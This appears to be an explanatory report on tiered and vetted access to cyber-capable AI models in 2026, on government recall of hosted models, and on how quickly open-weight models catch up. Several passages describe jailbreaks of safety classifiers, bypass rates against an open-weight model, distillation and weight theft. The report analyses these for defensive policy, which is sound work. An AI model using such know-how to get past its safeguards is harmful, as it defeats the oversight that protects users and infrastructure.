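# Vetted access to dangerous AI models, and how governments could recall one

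## What do tiered access and recall mean for an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence. People use such models to write, do research and program. A model that programs well is also good at spotting mistakes in programs, including security flaws that let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. A defender may ask a model to find these flaws in order to fix them, and an attacker may ask the same question and use the same answer to break in before the flaws are fixed.

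In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually strong in this skill, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found another in FFmpeg, a common video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, though it also says both flaws have been patched.

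Under tiered access, a developer gives the full model to vetted users and a more restricted version to everybody else. Vetted users are people or organisations the developer has checked and approved, and US officials and companies often call them "trusted partners". Since 2026, several developers have chosen this approach over withholding a dangerous model or selling it to everyone. A recall means taking a model back from people who already use it, whether the developer or a government makes the decision. How well tiered access or a recall works depends first on where the model is physically located.

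### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on its own servers or a cloud company's, and users send requests over the internet and get answers. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download the file.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the file. The developer can therefore see who is making requests, refuse some of them, limit their number, change the rules and close accounts.

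A developer withdraws a hosted model by shutting off access to it on the servers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was withdrawing two models from all its customers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Any cloud companies that resell the model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft did with Mythos Preview, must also cut off access, but users don't have to do anything.

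Downloaded weights are harder to control than a hosted model. Shevlane gives two reasons: the giver of information cannot later revoke it, and the people who receive it can pass it on. Limiting who may download the weights offers only partial protection. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that Stability AI at first offered only a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Large models need hardware that few people own, which reduces the number who can run a copy but does not recover any copies. Developers can also use technical locks, such as weights that work only with a secret key or a licence that expires, but Shevlane judged these likely to be less secure than hosting. Recalling weights that are already on other people's machines can at best slow their spread.

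A hosted model can still be copied. A thief can steal the model file from the server, or a competitor can train a new model on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill its models. Switching off the original would not disable a stolen or distilled copy.

### Classifiers and jailbreaks

A model with dangerous skills needs safeguards if the public is to use it. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public on 9 June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one of them detects a request in its area, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions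 on average, and conceded that the classifiers were strict enough to catch some harmless requests too. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because a security professional and a criminal can ask the same thing in the same words.

Classifiers work for hosted models because they run on servers that the user cannot tamper with. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the classifiers, and can also retrain it until it no longer refuses.

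A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses) spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic says it expects somebody to find universal jailbreaks eventually, and aims to make them so slow and costly that its monitoring catches them before they spread. In June, the company and the US government disagreed mainly over whether a narrow jailbreak is reason enough to recall a model.

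### Staged release, tiered access and recall

Discussions of AI release often run together three ideas that answer different questions.

In a staged release, the developer opens a model to larger and larger groups over time, watching for trouble at each step. Once the release is complete, everyone has the same access.

Tiered access determines what each user gets at a given moment, and it can last indefinitely. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and, on the same day, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that the underlying model is the same. The cyber safeguards are on for the public and off for the small group. Tiers also do not have to run from less access to more. Anthropic planned a version for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards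 off and the cyber safeguards still on, so a vetted biologist and a vetted network defender would each have access that the other lacked.

Recall takes away access that users already have. It can be partial. The June letter demanded only that foreign nationals lose access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic responded by turning both off for everyone. A developer can also keep a model running and move some users down a tier, make a classifier stricter, or send one kind of request to a weaker model. If tiers already exist, a recall can be little more than reassigning users among them.

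A developer can stop or reverse a staged release of a hosted model at any step, but it can only stop a staged release of weights, because it cannot undo the stages already completed.

### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

In the best-known early staged release, OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, one size at a time. In February 2019 it announced four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It held back the others for fear that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-weight model in May, the 774-million-weight model in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, nine months after the first.

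OpenAI used the interval to look for harm. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that the company gave four research institutions early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. This was vetted access on a small scale. Researchers at Cornell studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the model. OpenAI also monitored public forums. It found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no clear sign that anyone had carried it out.

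That result could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI could not tell which from its monitoring, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring was poorly suited to detecting skilled state-backed groups. The episode did show how briefly withholding a model can keep it out of others' hands. Before the nine months were over, students working independently had replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its version.

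Shevlane later denied that GPT-2 was an example of controlled access. Limiting the model's size was a crude control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it freely. OpenAI had instead used "selective disclosure", sharing some information and withholding the rest. Shevlane thinks this fails for technology that can both help and harm, because no amount of information permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had tried to find one with their chatbot DialoGPT, because they worried that its replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute online had a working chatbot.

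Shevlane calls the alternative structured access, in which users interact with a model in controlled ways but never receive its weights. It needs both use controls, which determine who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. The early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service to approved users. OpenAI generally allowed them to extract keywords from a text, forbade generating spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. Shevlane already mentions that such a service makes it possible to offer "tiered access for different types of actors" and to revoke a capability.

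The obvious objection to tiered access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules on who gets what, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane adds that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point is a good one, but the first depends on how strong the public rules are when a decision has to be made.

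Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and had since moved to the AI company Hugging Face, replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels:

1. fully closed, with no access outside the developer
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, usually through a simple chat or image page
4. access through a cloud service or programming interface, which allows more kinds of use and research
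5. downloadable weights
6. fully open, with the training data and all other components published too

The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. Solaiman treats gating, which means restricting access to selected people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, cloud or downloadable access, but calls it unreliable for downloads. The scheme awkwardly lists staged release as a level, although it is a path between levels; Solaiman notes that GPT-2 began as a staged release and would now count as downloadable. Solaiman also found that restricted release of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for the more powerful models of large companies.

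### Measured cyber capability

In 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of a forecast that used the model's size as a proxy for danger. In 2026, developers began to withhold models because of how they performed in hacking tests. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

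Outside tests supported at least part of the alarm. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already moving fast. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which are hacking puzzles common in security training. The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that take many steps to break through. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside, so the scores are weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded target. The institute also concluded that a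 newer version of the same model can be notably more capable without a new product launch. A decision about who may use a model can therefore go out of date even if the model's name doesn't change.

Test results did not settle where to draw the line, and two companies with models of roughly similar strength, at least on some tests, chose quite different restrictions, each by its own standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first of those ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records the sceptics' point that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI still put GPT-5.5 on general sale and relied on tiers, with classifiers for everyone and fewer refusals for defenders it had vetted.

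The US government then began to set its own standard. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order calls for a classified test of cyber capability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold.

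### The US bodies involved

Four other parts of the US government recur in this story, and their powers differ a good deal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It can require a company to get a licence before exporting them. Its *BIS guiding principles* commit it to act on credible evidence that an export threatens US security, state its rules clearly and apply them consistently.

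The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models but cannot compel a developer to submit one. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Its website has since listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. That site, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also carries a new name because the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "AI", as Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

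The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across departments, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. Under the executive order, the NSA consults the director before deciding that a model is covered.

The Department of Homeland Security acts through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under the order, CISA must issue binding directives for defending civilian federal systems and help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA also works with the NSA and the Treasury to design a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government a covered model before other trusted partners receive it.

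The same section of the Federal Register text says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

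## How does access for vetted users work in practice?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department acted against, are the same model with different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic gave organisations it had chosen access to the version with looser safeguards. By October security teams could apply for that version through a process that included identity checks, and OpenAI and Google were running their own access programmes.

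### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in April to share Mythos Preview with organisations whose software many others rely on. It named eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and four other technology companies (Apple, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. This choice makes sense because one repair to the Linux kernel protects every server that installs the update.

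Partners were to use the model on their own systems, for instance to search code for flaws or to run penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to expose weaknesses). Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 for every million they received. Those prices have since fallen to $8 and $40 for the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

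In June the programme roughly quadrupled. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic required every new member to meet its security requirements first, but selected them by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

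Hardly any organisation meets that standard. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the strongest tools, but the list had 200 members, far too few to reach them. The list also had commercial effects, because it included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and left out many of their competitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) called selective access a new centre of power because an advantage in security now comes from access to models as well as from talent, data and infrastructure.

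### Two versions of one model

When Anthropic launched the pair on 9 June, Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 as the successor to Mythos Preview. (The April model was Mythos Preview, though some law firms' notes on the later dispute date Mythos 5 to April.) A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to open such a model to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

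The arrangement depends on the classifiers being hard to bypass. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in *AISN #75* that Anthropic had judged the unguarded version too risky for the public, so if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5, the public has access to roughly what Anthropic meant to withhold. Anthropic responds that classifiers are one of several safeguards. It also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past traffic for patterns of misuse.

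After Fable 5 returned to the market in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its cyber classifiers sort requests:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, wiping data, sabotaging power or water equipment, hiding from security software | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other models miss | Blocks, until Anthropic can tell who is asking |
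| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allows many requests, but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allows, apart from errors |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection, but forbids them because attackers gain far more from them. In the high-risk dual-use category, a legitimate request differs from a criminal one only in who is doing the work and on whose authority. A classifier cannot determine either from the text of a request, so a developer that wants to allow such work has to check the user as well.

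The search for software flaws falls into two of the categories, and the boundary between them changes as other models improve. Fable 5 is supposed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to permit the rest. When a competitor releases a better model, a request that was high-risk last month can become low-risk without any change in Fable 5. This standard is reasonable, since blocking what anyone can get elsewhere only hurts defenders. But someone has to keep measuring what the other models can do, and for now the developer does this itself.

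Anthropic sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band of deliberate false alarms the "safety margin", and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because a prompt that gets just past what the classifiers block usually reaches only harmless material. But it inconveniences ordinary programmers, because the classifier that Anthropic retrained during the June dispute flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

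Which weaker model answers a blocked request now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version still sends cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to Claude Opus 5, and companies that build on the model through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves. Users see a notice when the switch happens, but Anthropic at first planned to omit it for requests about building frontier AI models, which Fable 5 also limits. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic dropped the plan after protests.

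### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

Defenders apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which at first had one level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. According to a September approval email that one recipient posted online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), approval lifts the default blocks on basic penetration testing and similar work. It covers a single account and only the uses described in the application. Ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct hacked machines, remain blocked.

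On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants and split the programme into three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Penetration testing, imitating attackers, writing exploits | Testing systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers |
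| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The first step is an identity check. An individual shows a physical passport or other government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the administrator who applies on its behalf also goes through a check.

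The applicant then describes the work, which is enough for Defense Access, but Red Team Access also requires evidence. A penetration testing firm can show a recognised accreditation such as CREST, or a recent credit for a flaw listed in the public CVE register. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's own attack team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

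Anthropic also wants to know how well the applicant protects its accounts, presumably because anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets the same access. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks on staff, organisation-controlled devices, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements in software, since a workspace with the wrong kind of key stays inactive, but it relies on the organisation's word for the background checks.

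The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier with the loosest safeguards, so Anthropic no longer decides alone who gets it. Operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify an organisation, and Anthropic directs most such operators to Defense Access. But existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access as a group, so a water company that joined Glasswing in June can have access that a similar company applying today would probably not get.

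After approval, most business customers still need an administrator to assign access to particular teams. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The customer therefore decides who in an approved organisation uses the model. In the June recall, Anthropic shut off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The new programme collects passports from individuals, but for an organisation it verifies the business and the person applying, so an order to exclude foreign nationals would probably still leave Anthropic dependent on what its customers know about their own staff.

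Anthropic seems to forbid slightly less than it did before. In every tier, the October rules ban denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious purpose. They do not name command-and-control servers, which the September email had excluded. The list of bans is not exhaustive, but Red Team Access explicitly covers developing offensive tools, so Anthropic may have opened part of its prohibited category to vetted users.

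### Access to the results only

A developer can also give people the benefit of a model without letting them give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because someone who can prompt a model can try to steer it. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 scans on code they own. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs. A person must approve the repairs, and customers cannot ask the model to turn a flaw into an exploit.

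Anthropic applies the same distinction to security companies that serve clients. A vetted company needs separate approval for each service it sells. It can get approval for a service if its own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that those staff have reviewed. It can also get approval for a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write prompts.

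This may be the easiest way to reach the hundreds of thousands of defenders Anthropic has in mind, because the company can check a few hundred products far more thoroughly than it can check all their users. But the product's designers must foresee what a defender will need.

### Logs, retention and withdrawal

Vetting users before giving them access cannot show what they do afterwards, so Anthropic keeps records. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, overriding earlier contracts that promised customers no storage. *Behold Mythos!* confirms that the rule covers business customers' data and that Anthropic will use the data to deal with malicious activity, not to train new models.

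Customers have reason to dislike the rule, because a month of a security team's prompts can contain details of unfixed flaws, which would make the stored data worth attacking. Anthropic has since softened its position. It is building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will run automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, eligible customers who already had an exemption from storage can keep it. The programme also normally requires that Anthropic's staff can review automated safety alerts. Amazon's Bedrock service does not support this yet, so Bedrock customers can join only if they have an exemption.

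Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove users who resell access to clients without approval. Rejected applicants can still use the public models and can reapply after seven days. Approved users can ask Anthropic's staff to review a mistaken block.

### One request from three people

Suppose a hospital runs its patient portal on server software with a publicly known flaw. Three people each ask an AI model to write a working exploit for the flaw, saying they want to check whether the hospital's server is vulnerable. This example applies Anthropic's published rules, though the company warns that its classifiers still block some permitted work in every tier.

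The first sender has an ordinary account and has gone through no checks. Writing exploits is high-risk dual use, so whatever purpose the sender states, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.2, and the sender gets a notice. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it will probably not write the exploit either, but it can explain the flaw and how to install the patch.

The hospital's IT team has Defense Access and sends the request to Mythos 5.2. The team's tier covers confirming and ranking flaws, so the model can help determine whether the server is affected and how urgent the repair is. Writing exploits requires the next tier up, and the model may stop before finishing one. If the team had never applied, it would get the same answer as the first sender. This may not hurt the hospital much, because it mainly needs to install the patch, and Fable 5 is meant to help anyone do that.

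The penetration tester gets the exploit because their firm has Red Team Access. The firm also needs approval to use the model in a service, since the hospital is a client. The hospital receives the reviewed report but doesn't prompt the model itself. A freelance tester with the same skills gets only what the hospital's IT team gets, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

### OpenAI and Google

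OpenAI's programme, originally Trusted Access for Cyber and now part of a product line called Daybreak, has two tiers above the standard one. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for businesses. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, what a tier unlocks depends on the model. Blue makes the older GPT-6 Sol refuse fewer security requests but has no effect on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where fewer refusals require Red. OpenAI also has models built for security work. Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. In effect, OpenAI combines tiers with a staged release, in which the most thoroughly vetted customers get the newest models first.

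The hospital team from the example would therefore have to use GPT-6 Sol instead of OpenAI's best model if it had only Blue access. A firm with Red access could test the hospital's server with the hospital's explicit permission, but could not pass its access on. Even approved users start with the normal safeguards. An administrator has to enable the looser ones, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also turn on a switch.

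OpenAI's login rules for individuals are stricter than Anthropic's. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, users must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those at banks, then log in with a passkey held on a hardware device. OpenAI's help pages specify a physical security key whose credentials cannot be copied to another device. OpenAI has moved the deadline for existing members from 1 September to 1 October. Applicants must also be adults with a paid plan in a supported region. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

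Individuals lose access if they switch off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key, and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI also removed a group of individual Blue users after it found a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. This was a small recall of access, and it affected people who may have done nothing wrong. OpenAI tells organisations that apply through its *Request Daybreak Access* form that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

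In July, Google offered a security model called Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners in a pilot (Google DeepMind, 2026). The full programme, the Fairwind Program, opened on 2 September with the model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) counted more than 650 partners at the launch, about three times as many as Glasswing had in June. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a comparable figure for its current programme on its application pages, so it is hard to say which company's programme is largest.

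Fairwind accepts only organisations. They apply through Google's cloud sales staff, and Google checks their security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, and must themselves track how those employees use it. They can use the model inside CodeMender, a Google tool that finds flaws in code and writes fixes.

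### Biology

Developers have been more cautious with biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still does not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, which rules it out for professional research. Useful work in these fields can closely resemble dangerous work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

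Researchers therefore need their own vetted route. Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so the penetration tester who gets a working exploit from Mythos 5.2 would still face the standard blocks when asking about toxins.

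OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a separate model for biology and drug discovery. In April, OpenAI offered it only to vetted business customers in the United States, and since 11 September it has offered it to eligible organisations worldwide. Early customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. OpenAI worked with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics to test how useful the model is, not how dangerous, using unpublished RNA sequences. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95% of human experts at predicting what a sequence does.

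OpenAI also runs two smaller schemes. One is a special access programme for selected institutions, in which OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use topics after reviewing an institution's biosafety and security controls. The other, Rosalind Biodefense, started in May. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted outside developers who build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

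OpenAI's main biology schemes vet institutions, while its security programme also accepts individuals. This fits how the two fields work. Independent researchers find many software flaws with only a laptop, so a programme that excluded them would lose useful defenders. Most work with dangerous organisms happens in laboratories that already answer to an institution's biosafety committee, so a developer can ask the institution to vouch for its scientists.

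## Does limiting a model to vetted users make anyone safer?

The argument for vetted access is that defenders can use a powerful tool to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good, so fewer flaws are left when attackers catch up. The argument fails if the lead is too short, if defenders don't use it, or if attackers get hold of the tool anyway. In cybersecurity, the record of 2026 supports a modest version of the argument. Defenders had a lead of roughly five months, during which they fixed hundreds of flaws in public and an unknown number in private, but far fewer than they found.

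The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, named the idea "differential access" in 2025. Its *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets riskier: promote access for everyone, manage access by putting certain defenders first, or deny access by default. Even the strictest approach gives defenders priority, because IAPS expects adversaries to get similar capabilities eventually. Glasswing began close to the strict end, and Anthropic's October tiers are a form of managed access.

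A public release would give the model to many more defenders as well as to attackers. Vetting is therefore worthwhile only if what the chosen defenders fix before attackers catch up outweighs what everyone else could have fixed with the same model. Nobody has measured this directly. The closest comparison is OpenAI's general sale of GPT-5.5. Sceptics, whose case Epoch AI sets out, point out that no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence against withholding such a model from the public entirely, but little evidence against tiered access, which OpenAI also used.

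### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was eroding the defenders' head start faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 is hosted, so an attacker has to get past its safeguards to use its full skill. The defenders' lead effectively ends when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, because anyone can then run it without a classifier.

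Two estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones seem to contradict each other. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* put an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, only 3.4 months behind.

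The usual method is to find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model and count the months between them. For example, the 3.4-month figure comes from matching GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The result depends on which tests go into the score. The shorter estimate uses an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Barry used an index of cybersecurity tests from the research group Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's own general index, open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first part of 2026, so the choice between testing cybersecurity and general ability probably explains much of the difference.

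Cyber skill sometimes lags less than general skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good overall as a model from December 2025, but about as good at cyber tasks as one from February 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. A single figure for the gap is therefore of little use unless readers know which tests it is based on.

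Defenders should plan around the cyber figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the gap between frontier and open-weight models as preparation time. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 separate hacking tasks and the seven-month estimate from simulated networks. AISI trusts the seven-month estimate less because it has fewer networks than tasks.

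The most direct check is to see how long an open-weight model took to catch up with a particular restricted one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lead was about five months. The lead may have been slightly shorter for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start over attackers, but that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They mean GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, though Barry's index still put it further behind than "similarly capable" suggests.

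The best open-weight model AISI tested in July was about as strong as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before the jump in capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 represented. Uren (2026) was therefore a few months early in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting Mythos no longer made sense.

Safeguards are a weak obstacle to misuse once a model's weights are publicly available. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. That study was Anthropic's test of a competitor's model, but researchers at Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser and met no refusals. Cost is not a great obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models whose performance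 it matched.

Z.ai briefly tried vetted access with GLM-5.3. It held back the model's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough time to fix flaws in a browser that ships updates weekly, but it is hardly enough for a program that a few volunteers maintain in their spare time.

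### Leaks and distillation

Attackers can also catch up by getting into the restricted model or by copying it. Press reports in spring 2026 described unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, and in June Semafor reported fears, not a confirmed breach, that a China-linked group had gained access. Every new member of a vetted programme adds logins that an intruder could steal, so admitting more defenders also raises the risk that attackers catch up. A stolen login does less lasting damage than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account.

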